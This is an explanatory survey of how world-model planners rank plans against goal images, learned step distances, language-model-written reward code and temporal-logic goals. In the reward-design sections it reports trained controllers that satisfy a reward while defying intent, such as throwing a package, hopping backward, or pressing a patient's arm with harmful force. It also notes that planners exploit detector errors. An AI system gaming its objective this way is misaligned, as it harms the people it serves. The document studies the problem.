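Zhou and colleagues compared codes instead of pixels. Their system, DINO-WM, uses DINOv2, an image encoder that other researchers had already trained on about 142 million images. The encoder stays fixed, and only the predictor learns, from recordings of the environment without rewards. They also trained TD-MPC2, which normally uses rewards to shape its codes, on the same data without rewards. It failed all four tasks for which they report success rates.

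V-JEPA 2-AC takes a similar approach with a real robot arm. *World Models* (2026) reports that the encoder was pretrained on over one million hours of internet video. *V-JEPA 2* (Assran, Bardes and colleagues, 2025) then trained the predictor on less than 62 hours of robot video, including failed attempts, and tested it in two laboratories that didn't appear in that video.

LeWorldModel is far smaller, and Maes and colleagues trained it on a single graphics processor in a few hours. Its encoder and predictor learn together, so the encoder could learn to give every frame the same code. The predictor would then never be wrong, and every plan would appear to reach the goal. A second term in the training loss prevents this by pushing the codes apart.

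| System | Training recordings | Success rates | Planning time |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINO-WM | 1,000 to 18,500 runs for each simulated task | Maze 98%, two rooms 96%, matching an arm's pose 92%, pushing a T-shaped block 90% | 53 seconds per plan |
| V-JEPA 2-AC | Internet video for the encoder, under 62 hours of robot video for the predictor | Reaching a point 100%; grasping a cup 65%, a box 25%; moving either while holding it 75%; picking up and placing a cup 80%, a box 65% | 16 seconds per action |
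| LeWorldModel | 10,000 runs for each simulated task, 20,000 for the T-shaped block | Pushing the T-shaped block 96% | Under 1 second per plan |

The planning times come from different machines and search settings. Maes and colleagues timed both simulated systems themselves and found that LeWorldModel planned 48 times faster than DINO-WM. They also measured a 92% success rate for DINO-WM on the T-shaped block, so the two systems' success rates differ only slightly. Assran and colleagues compared their system with a planner built on Cosmos, a video-generation model. That planner needed four minutes per action and never completed a pick-and-place task.

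Each robot result comes from ten trials per laboratory. The arm placed the box successfully in 80% of trials in one laboratory and 50% in the other. It also succeeded less often in the test of grasping the box than in the full pick-and-place task, which includes a grasp, so the success rates may depend a good deal on the set-up and the goal images.

Sommer and Schilling (2026) retested LeWorldModel in *Reinforced Planning with Latent World Models*. With the cross-entropy method and goals 25 steps away, it succeeded on 84% of two-room tasks and 74% of tasks in which a simulated arm moves a cube. With goals 100 steps away, these rates fell to 13.3% and 58%. The cube results are weaker than they look because an arm that does nothing succeeds on 56% of the 25-step tasks and 45.3% of the 100-step ones.

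Sommer and Schilling then replaced the cross-entropy method with a network trained to improve plans. It used nine rollouts per plan instead of 9,000 and succeeded on 92.7% of cube tasks at 25 steps and 85.3% at 100. Part of the gain came from scoring forecasts with a learned estimate of the steps remaining instead of the distance between codes. In some of the failures, the gripper missed the cube but the model had forecast that the cube would stick to it. After further training on data that included such failures, the success rate at 25 steps rose to 95%. The network has to be retrained for each predictor and each distance to the goal, whereas the cross-entropy method needs no training.

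### What a picture over-specifies

"The cup is on the shelf" is true of many frames, since the handle can point either way, the curtains can be open or closed, and the arm can be anywhere. A goal image shows only one of these frames, and any difference from it that the codes record can add to the cost.

The robot can't control some of these differences. If the owner takes the picture at noon and the robot works in the evening, every plan ends with the wrong light. This wouldn't change which plan the robot chooses if it added the same amount to every plan's cost. But if light and position affect the same numbers in the code, a plan that puts the cup slightly out of place can have a lower cost than one that puts it in the right place, because the error in position offsets the difference in light.

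Differences that the robot can change may cause more trouble. Suppose the picture shows a newspaper on the table, and the owner has since moved it to the sofa. A plan that shelves the cup and brings the newspaper back will score better than one that only shelves the cup. If the robot has time to move only one object, it may choose the newspaper, since it fills more of the frame than the cup.

The published success rates are weak evidence about this problem, because the tests often count incidental details of the picture as part of the goal. In Zhou and colleagues' version of the block task, both the block and the pusher must end up in the right place. In their arm task, the whole arm must match the picture, whereas the original task required only the tip to reach a target. Maes and colleagues take each goal image from a later moment in the same recording as the starting frame, which guarantees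 that the goal is reachable but also means that the camera and background match. A photograph taken by the robot's owner would be a harder test, since these might differ.

An encoder can remove some of the excess detail by leaving it out of the code. When Maes and colleagues abruptly changed an object's colour in a video, LeWorldModel's prediction error rose much less than when they moved objects to random places. This suggests that colour has little effect on its codes, which helps when colour is irrelevant to the goal but is a problem when the owner wants the red cup.

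The codes can also lose information the user does care about. Maes and colleagues trained small networks to estimate physical quantities from LeWorldModel's codes in the cube task. The correlation between estimated and true values was 0.999 for the cube's position but only 0.16 for its rotation about the vertical axis. If a user supplied a picture of the cube turned by 30 degrees, the planner would have almost no information about the turn.

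### What a picture leaves out

One picture can't express "any shelf", because it has to show a particular shelf. If that shelf is full and the one below it is empty, the planner will choose between the lower shelf and the floor only by which happens to have a code closer to the picture's.

The goal "never spill" applies to the whole journey, but C depends only on the last forecast. With a picture of a dry floor as the goal, C penalizes a puddle that is still visible at the end, but not tea that has soaked into the rug under the table or a spill that the robot wiped up on the way.

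"Without waking anyone" depends on sound and on people in other rooms, which the picture doesn't show. Two plans that end in identical frames get the same score, even if one of them wakes someone. Objects out of view don't affect the score either. If the cup belongs in a closed cupboard, the picture shows a shut door, and the planner can match it by closing the door while the robot still holds the cup in its other hand, outside the frame.

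A picture also doesn't specify how bad each failure is. The planning rule needs a number for every outcome, and a goal image identifies only one of the best outcomes. The owner may much prefer a cup left on the table to a cup broken under the shelf, but the planner ranks these failures by how close their codes are to the picture's code, which depends on how the encoder was trained. Distances between codes can mislead a planner even when nothing breaks.

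Finally, somebody has to know what success looks like and be able to produce the picture. This is easy in a simulator, because the program can draw any scene. In a kitchen, the owner has to put the cup on the shelf to photograph it, which is the very task the robot was meant to do. The effort may be worthwhile for a chore that the robot will repeat every day. But an owner who wants a better-organized kitchen and doesn't know how to arrange it can't produce the picture, and a guest's feeling of welcome has no definite appearance.

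### More pictures, classifiers and generated images

An owner who would accept either of two shelves can supply a picture of each, but how the planner combines them matters. If z₁ and z₂ are the codes of the two pictures and z̄ is the point halfway between them, then adding the costs gives

> ‖z − z₁‖² + ‖z − z₂‖² = 2‖z − z̄‖² + ½‖z₁ − z₂‖².

The last term is the same for every plan, so the planner would aim for the halfway point, which may not correspond to any sensible scene. Taking the smaller of the two costs avoids this, because a plan that reaches either picture then has zero cost. This works for the shelves the owner has photographed, but the goal "any shelf" calls for a classifier like the one in *Visual Foresight*, which can recognize success in scenes that none of the examples show.

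A classifier can also cover some goals about what happens along the way. If it can recognize spills, the planner can apply it to every forecast frame and reject any plan with a spill in view. Rejecting noisy plans would require a predictor that also forecasts sound. But a few examples always fit more than one goal. If the fork is to the right of the plate in all five pictures, it may also be in the right half of the table in all five. Which goal the classifier picks out depends on the tasks it was trained on earlier, so its designers have to choose those tasks well.

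Assran and colleagues used a sequence of pictures for their pick-and-place tests. The first image showed the arm grasping the object, the second showed the object near its destination, and the third showed it in place. The system planned toward the first image for 4 steps, the second for 10 and the third for 4. Such intermediate targets, or subgoals, keep each search short, but people have to work out the stages and supply a picture of each. The pictures also constrain only a few moments, so a robot carrying a cup of tea can still spill it between two of them.

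A generator could produce the goal image from a written request, so the owner wouldn't have to take a photo. Zhou and colleagues compared their system with AVDC, a 2023 model that generates a video of a task from a first frame and a written goal. AVDC's frames looked realistic, but objects sometimes changed drastically within a single step, and the model struggled to reach the exact goal. Video generators have improved since then, so this is weak evidence about current ones. Even a generator that got the physics exactly right would have to choose details the request left out, such as which shelf to use, which way the handle points and where the arm is, and the planner would treat all of them as part of the request.

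## Why can distance to a goal image mislead a planner, and what do learned distances fix?

A planner with a goal image picks the plan whose forecast is closest to that image, so a poor measure of closeness can make it pick a bad plan even when every forecast is right. *Know Thyself* (2021) showed this by giving the planner the simulator itself as a perfect predictor. A simulated arm had to push one of three objects 10 cm to match a goal image in which the arm didn't appear. When the planner minimized pixel distance, the object ended up within 1 cm of its target in only 16% of trials. The arm covers many pixels, so the planner reduced the distance by moving the arm out of view instead of pushing the object. With a measure that ignored the robot's own pixels, the success rate was 95%.

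### Distance between codes

Comparing codes instead of pixels doesn't remove the problem, because a model can learn to predict its own codes well without the distances between them matching any distance in the world. *Latent World Models Should Plan with Distances Along the Latent Manifold* (You, Tao and colleagues, 2026) examined this in LeWorldModel. In the TwoRoom task, the agent is a dot, and only its position varies in the picture. The planner reached 91% of goals 25 steps away but only 27% of goals 75 steps away. In every failed run, the dot got trapped in one region.

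To find out why, they placed the dot at every open position on a fine grid and computed the squared distance between each picture's code and the goal's code. For one goal, they compared this code distance with the length of the shortest walkable path, using the Spearman correlation, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely and near 0 when they are unrelated. The correlation was 0.91 within 12 pixels of the goal but −0.17 over all positions. The traps were regions far from the goal where the code distance was lower than everywhere around them.

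The codes do contain the dot's position. Methods that draw a flat map of the codes using only each code's nearest neighbours recovered the layout of the two rooms, while methods based on straight-line geometry folded the rooms onto each other. You et al. therefore suggest that the codes lie near a curved surface. Two codes could then have a small squared distance but be far apart along the surface, just as two towns on a rolled-up map can be a millimetre apart through the paper but far apart along it.

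Their remedy, the Neighborhood Graph Cost, measures along it. They encode a random sample of training frames and link two codes if each is among the other's 15 nearest. The length of a link is the ordinary distance between its ends, and Dᵢⱼ is the length of the shortest chain of links from code vᵢ to code vⱼ. For a forecast q and a goal g, the cost is

> C(q, g) = min over i, j of (‖q − vᵢ‖ + Dᵢⱼ + ‖vⱼ − g‖),

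where vᵢ is one of the four sampled codes nearest to q, and vⱼ one of the four nearest to g. If q and g are close neighbours, the cost is just the distance between them. The encoder, predictor and search stay the same, and planning takes at most 7% longer.

| Task and steps to the goal | Squared distance | Graph cost | Squared distance, exact forecasts | Graph cost, exact forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
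| TwoRoom, 75 | 27% | 95% | 19% | 100% |
| Reaching with a two-joint arm, 100 | 81% | 100% | not tested | not tested |
| Moving a cube, 100 | 35% | 51% | 38% | 74% |
| Pushing a T-shaped block, 100 | 13% | 28% | 13% | 36% |

The exact forecasts came from running each candidate plan in the simulator, on a smaller set of trials. With squared distance, exact forecasts made little difference or did slight harm, and quadrupling the number of candidate plans raised the success rate by at most 3.2 points. When You and colleagues kept the sampled codes but replaced the chains with straight lines between them, success on the farthest TwoRoom goals dropped from 95% to 41%, so most of the gain comes from following the surface.

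*The Objective Is the Bottleneck* (2026) reports a similar decline in the same task, from reaching 94% of goals 25 steps away to reaching 26% of goals 100 steps away. Of three versions of the model, the one with the least accurate one-step predictions did best on distant goals.

The graph cost still has trouble with contact, because a gripper holding a cube looks almost the same as one a few millimetres away, even though only the first can lift it. You et al. also took their start and goal images from recordings used to train the world model, so nobody yet knows how well the graph works in a new room.

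### A wall between the robot and its goal

Distance to a goal can rank two plans in the wrong order. Suppose a robot stands on a tiled floor at column 1, row 0, and its goal is at column 5, row 0. The floor has rows 0 to 4, and a wall fills column 3 except for a doorway in row 4. The robot moves one tile at a time, never diagonally, and plans three moves ahead.

| Plan | Final position | Straight-line distance to the goal | Steps still needed |
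|---|---|---|---|
| Move right once, then wait | Column 2, row 0 | 3 | 11 |
| Move up three times | Column 1, row 3 | 5 | 9 |

A planner that minimizes straight-line distance chooses the first plan, which takes the robot up to the wall. From there, every other tile within three moves is farther from the goal in a straight line, so the robot never leaves. The planner would have to plan eight moves ahead, through the doorway and partway down the other side, to find a closer tile. A planner that minimizes the steps still needed chooses the second plan, and the robot keeps going to the doorway.

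Planning further ahead is an alternative, but it gives the planner more sequences to search and the predictor more steps over which errors build up, as Mylonas and Spyropoulos (2026) point out in *Learning Latent Goal Costs for Visual World-Model Planning with an Expanding Curriculum*. *The Planning Limits of Latent World Models* (2026) finds that latent world models can guide planning only when the target is close to the end of the imagined trajectory.

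Liu, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Aim Short to Reach Far*, proved that a planner can stall in this way even with exact predictions and a perfect search over short plans. In their example, the agent moves forward along the curve y = x² toward the goal (2, 4). Its squared distance to the goal is about 15.3 at (−1.5, 2.25) and rises to 18 at (−1, 1). The agent never moves, because standing still scores better than any plan too short to reach the part of the curve that comes back toward the goal.

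### Counting the steps

The last column of the table above is a distance defined by time. Write d\*(s, g) for the smallest number of actions that takes the world from state s to state g, or infinity if no sequence of actions does. This number is never negative, and it is zero only when s and g are the same. It also satisfies the triangle inequality,

> d\*(s, g) ≤ d\*(s, y) + d\*(y, g),

because joining the shortest route from s to y with the shortest route from y to g gives a route from s to g of that total length.

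Unlike an ordinary distance, d\* can depend on direction. A robot can knock a cup off a shelf in one movement but needs many to put it back, and if the cup breaks, no sequence of movements restores it. Such a distance is called a quasimetric. The squared distance between two codes and the Neighborhood Graph Cost are both the same in either direction. Sommer and Schilling prove that no symmetric distance can equal d\* for every pair of states when some changes are harder to undo than to make.

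A network can learn such distances from recordings of a robot without any hand labelling, because every frame has a known time. *Dynamical Distance Learning for Semi-Supervised and Unsupervised Skill Discovery* (Hartikainen, Geng and colleagues, 2019) trained a network to take two frames from the same run, at times i and j, and predict the gap j − i. But the network learns the average time the robot took, and a robot that wanders takes much longer than necessary. The method therefore alternates between training the robot to reduce the distance and refitting the distance to the robot's new behaviour.

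The estimate is also too optimistic about risk, because it uses only pairs of frames from the same run. Suppose one route to the goal takes two steps but usually ends in a pit, while another takes three and always works. Every run that reached the goal by the risky route took two steps, so that route looks shorter. Hartikainen and colleagues reduced this problem by penalizing the total distance added up over the whole run, so ending up in the pit brings a large penalty. They found that this also worked better in simulations without chance events and said they didn't fully understand why.

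Tian, Nair and colleagues (2020), in *Model-Based Visual Planning with Self-Supervised Functional Distances*, estimated the shortest time from a fixed set of random movements. They used Q-learning, which can estimate the value of the best behaviour from recordings of much worse behaviour. The agent gets a reward of 1 for arriving at the goal, and each step of delay multiplies the reward by a factor γ below 1. If everything is deterministic, the best achievable value after taking action a in state s is

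> Q(s, a, g) = γᵈ,

where d is the smallest number of steps still needed after the action. With γ = 0.9, an action that leaves ten steps to go has a value of about 0.35, and taking the logarithm to base 0.9 gives back the ten. Training moves each estimate toward 1 if the next frame is the goal, and otherwise toward γ times the best value available from the next frame. The network can thus join pieces of different recordings into a route that no single recording contains.

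Tian and colleagues built a planner that uses a video predictor to find actions that minimize this distance. With it, a real robot arm closed a drawer in 7 of 10 trials and opened one in 8 of 10, compared with 0 and 5 for a planner using pixel error. Planning with the predictor still helped. In a simulated task with one object to push, the system succeeded in 55.2% of trials with planning and 19.2% when it chose actions from Q alone.

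Hartikainen and colleagues' system failed to learn its task when they replaced the time gaps with a Q-learning style of update, whereas Tian and colleagues got better results from Q-learning than from time gaps. Differences in the data may explain these opposite results, because time gaps from a robot that keeps improving are much closer to the shortest times than gaps from random movement.

Later methods build the triangle inequality into the network. *Option-aware Temporally Abstracted Value for Offline Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes one such method, Quasimetric Reinforcement Learning (2023), which trains the network to make the distances between states as large as possible while keeping the distance between consecutive frames at no more than one step. The triangle inequality then limits the distance between any two states to the number of steps in the shortest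 recorded chain between them, and training increases the distance to that limit.

The network also has to allow the distance from x to y to differ from the distance from y to x. *Multistep Quasimetric Learning for Scalable Goal-conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a design that adds a symmetric part to a part that counts only positive differences. If each state is represented by one number, 3 for x and 1 for y, the distance from x to y is 2 + 2 = 4, and the distance from y to x is 2 + 0 = 2 because 1 − 3 is negative.

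When actions have uncertain results, the distance to a goal could mean the expected time to reach it or the chance of ever reaching it. *Learning Temporal Distances* (2024) notes that the two coincide in deterministic worlds, and derives a distance from contrastive learning, in which a network learns to tell frames that followed a given frame from unrelated ones. *Offline Goal-conditioned Reinforcement Learning with Quasimetric Representations* (2025) combines such estimates with a quasimetric network to handle uncertain results and still join recordings together.

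### Changing the cost, the variables or the target

Mylonas and Spyropoulos changed only how the planner measures distance to the goal. They kept an existing image encoder and a trained world model fixed, and added a small network, the adapter, that transforms the codes of the forecast and the goal before the planner compares them. The original distance usually works close to a goal, so they first had the planner solve easy cases that started nearby. Later frames in a successful run are mostly closer to reaching the goal than earlier ones, and the adapter learned to give them a smaller distance to it. They then moved the starting positions outward in stages and repeated the process.

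In 50 tests in a two-room world, with goals the adapter hadn't been trained on, the adapted cost raised the success rate from 54% to 98%. For goals in the other room, successes rose from 6 to 24 out of 25. In a U-shaped maze, the overall success rate rose from 82% to 96%. When the wall and doorway were moved, the adapted cost still ordered 85.8% of position pairs correctly, compared with 71.9% for the original cost, though planning wasn't tested in the new layouts. The method used 6,121 practice runs for a ball with two coordinates, and the number of starting positions it needs is expected to grow quickly with more dimensions.

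*Time-to-Goal* (2026) also changes only the cost, by putting a learned temporal distance on top of an unchanged LeWorldModel. *Progress-JEPA* (2026) uses a directed temporal distance in both training and planning.

A better distance measure can't help if the codes have lost the relevant details. Hara and Suzuki (2026), in *Supervise What Decides Success*, tried to read the position of a robot's hand from LeWorldModel's codes in a cube-stacking task. The median error was 3.2 cm, but a trial counted as a success only if the hand was within 2 cm of its target. They changed the codes by adding a training term that penalized the model if a linear formula couldn't recover the quantities in the success criterion from them. The error fell to 0.14 cm when they trained on the hand's position. They discarded the formula after training and planned with the same squared distance as before.

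Training on every quantity in the criterion raised the success rate by 5.05 points for stacking, 3.5 for pushing the T-shaped block and 3.4 for moving a cube. It made no significant difference in a fourth task, putting a pod into a coffee machine. These gains are much smaller than the adapter's, but all the goals here were 25 steps away with no walls, so the tests measure precision near the goal more than finding a way around obstacles. Most of the results come from one training run each. Five stacking models trained with different settings and random seeds gained between 1.35 and 11.35 points.

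*Learning Commute-Time-Preserving World Models for Planning* (2026) proposes changing the variables more thoroughly, by training the codes so that squared distance is proportional to commute time, the average time a random walk takes to get from one state to another and back. Because a round trip takes the same average time from either end, these distances can't show that a change is easy to make but hard to undo.

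Liu and colleagues kept the codes and the squared distance but changed the target. Their method, Anchored Planning, searches old recordings for a stretch that begins like the current frame and ends like the goal image. It takes the frame five steps into that stretch as a temporary target, plans toward it, and searches again. In the wall example, a recording of a robot going through the doorway would give a target a few tiles up from the start, close enough for straight-line distance to work well.

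In tests on LeWorldModel's four tasks, with goals 100 to 150 steps away, this raised the average success rate from 9.2% to 59.8% with the same predictor and search settings. LeWorldModel's own planner, which looks 25 actions ahead, reached 26.6%. Two rounds of search toward a near target beat thirty rounds toward the final goal on every task. In the block-pushing task, all 89 successful runs included a detour, in which the error grew by a set margin before the run succeeded.

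The method is given the number of steps between the start and the goal in the original recording, and uses it to decide how long a stretch to look for. In a version that chooses among recorded actions, the success rate fell from 83.8% to 9.6% when Liu and colleagues stopped shortening the stretch as the robot advanced. A person who photographs a cup on a shelf doesn't know how many steps away it is, so a household robot would have to estimate the number, perhaps with a learned distance.

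### Which differences matter to the user

Steps-to-goal is a better guide than distance between codes, but it still counts the moves needed to reproduce everything in the picture, including putting back the newspaper that the owner moved after taking the photograph. If somebody has thrown the newspaper away, no plan can reach the pictured scene, so the exact number of steps is infinite for every plan and the planner can't choose among them. A trained network would produce finite numbers instead, but nothing in its training makes the cup count for more than the newspaper.

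Most of the large gains reported above provide little evidence about whether learned distances keep a planner from matching irrelevant details in the goal image. Only one thing moves in the images of the two-room worlds, so there is nothing irrelevant for the planner to match.

Tian and colleagues suspected that a learned distance would depend too much on the robot arm's position, because that position strongly predicts how long a change takes. So they added training pairs in which the arm was in a similar pose but the objects were probably in different places. This raised success at pushing objects, especially when the goal image showed the arm far from the object, but it made the planner less precise about the arm's position. The change is worthwhile if the goal is to close a drawer, but not if it is to put the arm in a particular place. The recordings are the same in both cases, so people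 who knew the tasks had to make the choice.

Hara and Suzuki's results support the same conclusion. Training the codes on the hand's position made no significant difference in the cube task, where the success criterion includes only the block. In the stacking task, training on the hand alone gained 5.9 points in trials where only the hand had to move and lost 8.2 points in trials where the robot had to carry the cube. Which quantities were worth keeping therefore depended on the criterion. Hara and Suzuki wrote the stacking criterion themselves, and it includes the hand's final position, which may not matter to someone who just wants the cubes stacked. They first considered a 4 cm tolerance for the hand, but many trials then counted as successes before the robot had moved, so they set it at 2 cm.

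The other methods get this information in different ways. Mylonas and Spyropoulos's method needs a signal that a run has reached the goal. In Ebert and colleagues' designated-pixel method, the user clicks on the object that should move. Hartikainen and colleagues' robot hand learned in eight hours to turn a valve by 180 degrees, and a person set its goal by choosing the best of a few final frames, ten times. Ten choices were enough because the learned distance guided the hand toward the chosen frame. But each choice selected a whole frame, including the incidental position of the fingers, which a criterion such as "the block is within 4 cm of its target" leaves out.

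## Can a goal stated in words be translated into a formula over predicted variables?

Someone has to write a criterion such as "the block is within 4 cm of its target" as a formula, and since 2023 researchers have used language models for this. The language model reads an instruction and writes a short program that computes the reward. The planner then uses that program as its evaluator and doesn't need the language model again until the goal changes.

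### Reward code

Yu, Gileadi and colleagues (2023), in *Language to Rewards for Robotic Skill Synthesis*, tried this on a simulated robot dog and a simulated arm with a human-like hand. The simulator was the predictor, and a planner searched in real time for the actions with the highest reward. For the instruction "Open the drawer", GPT-4 wrote two reward terms:

```
set_l2_distance_reward("palm", "drawer_handle")
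set_joint_fraction_reward("drawer", 1)
```

The first term rewards the robot for bringing its palm close to the handle, and the second for opening the drawer. With the default weights, they amount to

> R = −5‖p − h‖² − 10(q − 1)²,

where p and h are the positions of the palm and the handle, and q is how far the drawer is open, from 0 to 1. The formula works only if the predictor outputs p, h and q, and if somebody has told the language model what they are called. Yu and colleagues gave GPT-4 a list of nine names, such as "apple" and "drawer_handle", and four functions, which cover distance, orientation, height and how far a joint is open. The prompt forbids it to invent others. A user of this system couldn't ask for a clean bowl, because no function measures cleanliness.

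GPT-4 first described the motion by filling in a template, then turned the description into code. When Yu and colleagues left out the first step, the code often rewarded the drawer being open but not the hand moving to the handle. The full system reliably handled 90% of 17 tasks, compared with 50% for a system in which the language model called ready-made movements.

The engineers did part of the interpretation in advance, when they chose and named the variables, and GPT-4 did more when it received the instruction. The user had to do the rest, for example by explaining that to moonwalk, the robot dog should walk backward while its feet swing as if it were walking forward. Yu and colleagues give "walk gracefully" as an example of a goal that is hard to put into words.

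A simulator provides object positions directly, but in a real kitchen they have to be measured. For their tests on a real robot arm, Yu and colleagues had to estimate the positions with an object detector and depth measurements. *Self-Improving Embodied Foundation Models* (2025) objects to reward code more generally on the grounds that measuring its variables outside simulation requires purpose-built instruments.

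*Eureka* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2023) lets GPT-4 write any Python function over the simulator's variables as the reward, without a fixed list of functions. GPT-4 receives the part of the simulator's source code that defines those variables. For a robot hand that has to turn an object to a target orientation, one such function combined the object's rotation, its spin and the distance from the fingertips to the object. Eureka generates 16 reward functions, trains a controller with each, keeps the best one, and gives GPT-4 statistics from the training to use in writing 16 more. After five rounds, its reward functions beat those of human experts on 83% of 29 tasks.

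However, Eureka picks the best reward function using a score that comes with each task. On 20 of the 29 tasks, this score is whether the robot succeeded. So someone had already turned the goal into a formula, and Eureka looked for a version that a controller could learn from more easily. The results are good evidence that language models can write useful reward code, but weak evidence that they can work out what counts as success.

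### Revising the code after watching the robot

Later systems try to avoid using the ready-made score. *Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Subramanian and colleagues, 2026) used a vision-language model to watch videos of each trained controller, rate how well it carried out the instruction, and revise the reward code. One instruction told a simulated humanoid to stand behind a package, maintain contact and push it to a goal location, but with Eureka's reward the humanoid threw the package.

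Their own system first produced a humanoid that leaned on the package with its torso. The vision-language model identified the weak hand contact, and the next version of the code multiplied the reward for moving the package by a term that is high only if both hands touch it. The package already reached its goal in every trial, but the rating for following the instruction rose from 0.30 to 0.68 out of 1 over the remaining rounds. Across four humanoid tasks, the system's average rating was 0.70, compared with 0.47 for Eureka, though it had slightly fewer successes. Another vision-language model assigned these ratings, so it could miss the same errors as the one that guided the revisions.

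Some words that sound like matters of style can be written as a formula. In *ROOT*, Sadikoglu, Taparia and colleagues (2026) asked for a robot dog that trots. A reward for forward speed can produce a dog that pulls itself along with its front legs and drags the hind ones. But in a trot, diagonally opposite legs move together, so a program can recognize a trot from the timing of the feet touching the ground. Their system, which also revises code after a model has analyzed the videos, scored 86.8% on a measure that includes this timing, against 79.6% for Eureka. On a spider-like creep by a four-legged robot, however, it scored 35.5%, against 54.4% for a method that learns its reward from a language model's preferences.

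The widest comparison so far is *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), which tested six published methods and 30 design choices under the same conditions. Only four of the choices clearly helped, and all four were simple, such as summarizing the feedback. ERA-U, a new method with no access to the benchmark's own score, did better on that score than nearly all the earlier methods that use it. This suggests that a human-written score isn't essential for finding good reward code.

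But a high score didn't mean the robot did what people would want. In two humanoid tasks, walking and crawling, 9 of 67 trained controllers earned more than 75% of the benchmark's reward, and the human raters found all nine unnatural. A hand-written program that made the humanoid hop along facing backward scored about as well. In another task, a robot meant to scratch a patient's itch pressed on the arm with more than 3,000 newtons, enough to cause severe pain. There were only two raters, both of them authors, though few people would dispute these cases.

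Watching the videos doesn't reliably catch such failures. The raters' judgments of whether the robot had completed the task correlated well with the benchmark's score for simple arm movements (0.78), but poorly for patient assistance (0.36) and humanoid tasks (0.26), where success depends on quantities such as force and speed. A model that revises reward code therefore needs measurements of these quantities as well as the video.

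The code can also depend on quirks of the simulator. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026) reports on a Eureka reward for a four-legged robot. The reward was developed only in simulation, with no random variation in the physics and no instruction about safety, and the real robot's forward speed was zero.

### Comparing a sentence with an image

If the predictor outputs frames and nobody has named any variables, an engineer can compare the sentence with the frame directly. CLIP, released in 2021, consists of two encoders, one for text and one for images. Its training pulls the codes of an image and its caption toward the same direction and pushes the codes of mismatched pairs apart. The score of a frame x is the cosine of the angle between the two codes,

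> r(x) = t · v(x) / (‖t‖ ‖v(x)‖),

where t is the code of the sentence and v(x) the code of the frame. A score of 1 means that they point in exactly the same direction.

In *Vision-Language Models are Zero-Shot Reward Models for Reinforcement Learning*, Rocamonde, Montesinos and colleagues (2023) used this score to train a controller for a simulated humanoid, with one sentence per task, such as "a humanoid robot kneeling". A planner could apply the same formula to predicted frames. The humanoid learned five of eight poses: kneeling, the lotus position, standing up, raising its arms and doing the splits. It put its hands on its hips in 64% of trials, and never crossed its arms or stood on one leg. Rocamonde and colleagues suspect that CLIP can't tell crossed arms from ordinary standing. The one-legged pose may be physically impossible for this humanoid because its feet are round.

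Success on kneeling depended on details unrelated to kneeling. The rate was 36% with the simulator's normal graphics, 91% with more realistic colours, and 100% when the camera also had a better view. It was 0% with each of the three smaller CLIP models tested. One author judged whether each trial succeeded, a procedure the paper describes as basic and possibly biased.

A sentence specifies fewer irrelevant details than a goal image, but v(x) still depends on everything in the frame, including the background. To reduce this effect, Rocamonde and colleagues wrote a second sentence for the neutral scene, "a humanoid robot", and gave extra weight to the part of the image's code that lies along the line between the two sentences' codes. This brought the scores for kneeling closer to human labels. Using only that part generally worked less well than mixing it with the full code, presumably because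 it leaves out some relevant information.

People did most of the interpretation for this method before anyone chose a goal, when they wrote captions for the training images. Those captions probably often describe kneeling but rarely give the precise position of a cup. Like a goal image, the score covers only one frame at a time.

Larger models do better, and Baumli, Baveja and colleagues found the same trend in two other visual environments in *Vision-Language Models as a Source of Rewards* (2023). Researchers have since trained models specifically to give rewards. *RoboReward* (2026) compared 22 models on recordings of real robots with human-checked labels, and its own 8-billion-parameter model was the most accurate overall. More accurate rewards also led to better-trained robots. The large general-purpose models available at the time still performed unevenly across robots and scenes, and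 long tasks with several stages were left for future work. Here, too, people did much of the interpreting in advance by deciding which recordings counted as successes.

### Goals in temporal logic

Reward code often handles the order of events poorly. In Yu and colleagues' system, the reward can't change over time, so a user who wanted an apple put away in a drawer had to specify the order outside the formula, by giving four instructions one after another: open the drawer, put the apple in, let go, and close the drawer.

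Temporal logic is a formal language for stating such orders. Roboticists used it well before language models could write code: in 2008, Kress-Gazit, Fainekos and Pappas published a method for translating structured English into robot controllers. The instruction "always keep the cup upright until it is on the shelf" becomes

> upright(cup) **until** (on(cup, shelf) **and** upright(cup)).

A forecast satisfies this formula if the cup is upright on the shelf in some frame and upright in every frame before it. Writing the formula requires deciding two points that the English leaves open. Without the second "upright(cup)", the robot could lay the cup on its side at the moment the cup reaches the shelf. This "until" also requires the cup to reach the shelf eventually, whereas a weaker version would also be satisfied if the robot held the cup upright forever.

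The formula says nothing about what "upright" and "on" mean in terms of the forecast. An engineer might define them like this:

| Predicate | Possible definition | Variables needed |
|---|---|---|
| upright(cup) | The cup leans less than 10° from vertical | The cup's orientation |
| on(cup, shelf) | The cup's base is within 1 cm of the shelf's surface and inside its edges | The positions of the cup and the shelf |

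A planner also needs a numerical score to distinguish plans that narrowly fail from plans that fail badly. A common solution is to score each predicate by its margin, which is positive when the predicate holds. Here the margins could be 1 − lean/10° for "upright" and 1 − gap/1 cm for "on". A frame's score is the smallest of its "on" margin and all the "upright" margins up to and including that frame. The plan's score is the highest score of any of its frames.

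Suppose the cup leans by 2°, 4°, 5° and 3° in the four frames of a forecast. In the last frame its base is 0.2 cm from the shelf, and in the others it is at least 4 cm away. The last frame has an "on" margin of 0.8, but the 5° lean has a margin of only 0.5, so the plan scores 0.5. A second plan ends with the cup exactly on the shelf but leans it by 14° on the way, so it scores −0.4 and the planner rejects it.

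The 10° limit is a judgement about spilling, and a full cup of tea would need a smaller one. Dividing tilt by 10° and gap by 1 cm also makes 10° of tilt count as much as 1 cm of gap. Whoever writes the formula, whether a person or a language model, has to make these choices before planning begins. If the predictor outputs only frames, a trained detector also has to estimate the tilt, and the planner will exploit the detector's errors however exact the logic is. "The robot doesn't leave until the guest feels welcome" fits the same pattern, but nobody knows how to compute its predicate, welcome(guest), from frames.

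### Checking a specification against a world model

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by David Dalrymple and colleagues, proposes using formal goals to rule out dangerous behaviour. It defines a guaranteed safe AI system as one with a quantitative safety guarantee produced by three components: a world model, a safety specification and a verifier. The specification states a property that people want the system to have. The verifier provides assurance that, according to the world model, the system has that property.

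Verification is a stricter use of a predictor than the planning rule, which permits a small chance of disaster if the other outcomes are good enough. A verifier could check that the cup stays upright in every course of events the model allows, or that the chance of a spill is below some limit. This check provides little assurance unless the model includes every effect relevant to the specification. Dalrymple and colleagues want the model to include too many possibilities rather than too few, where feasible.

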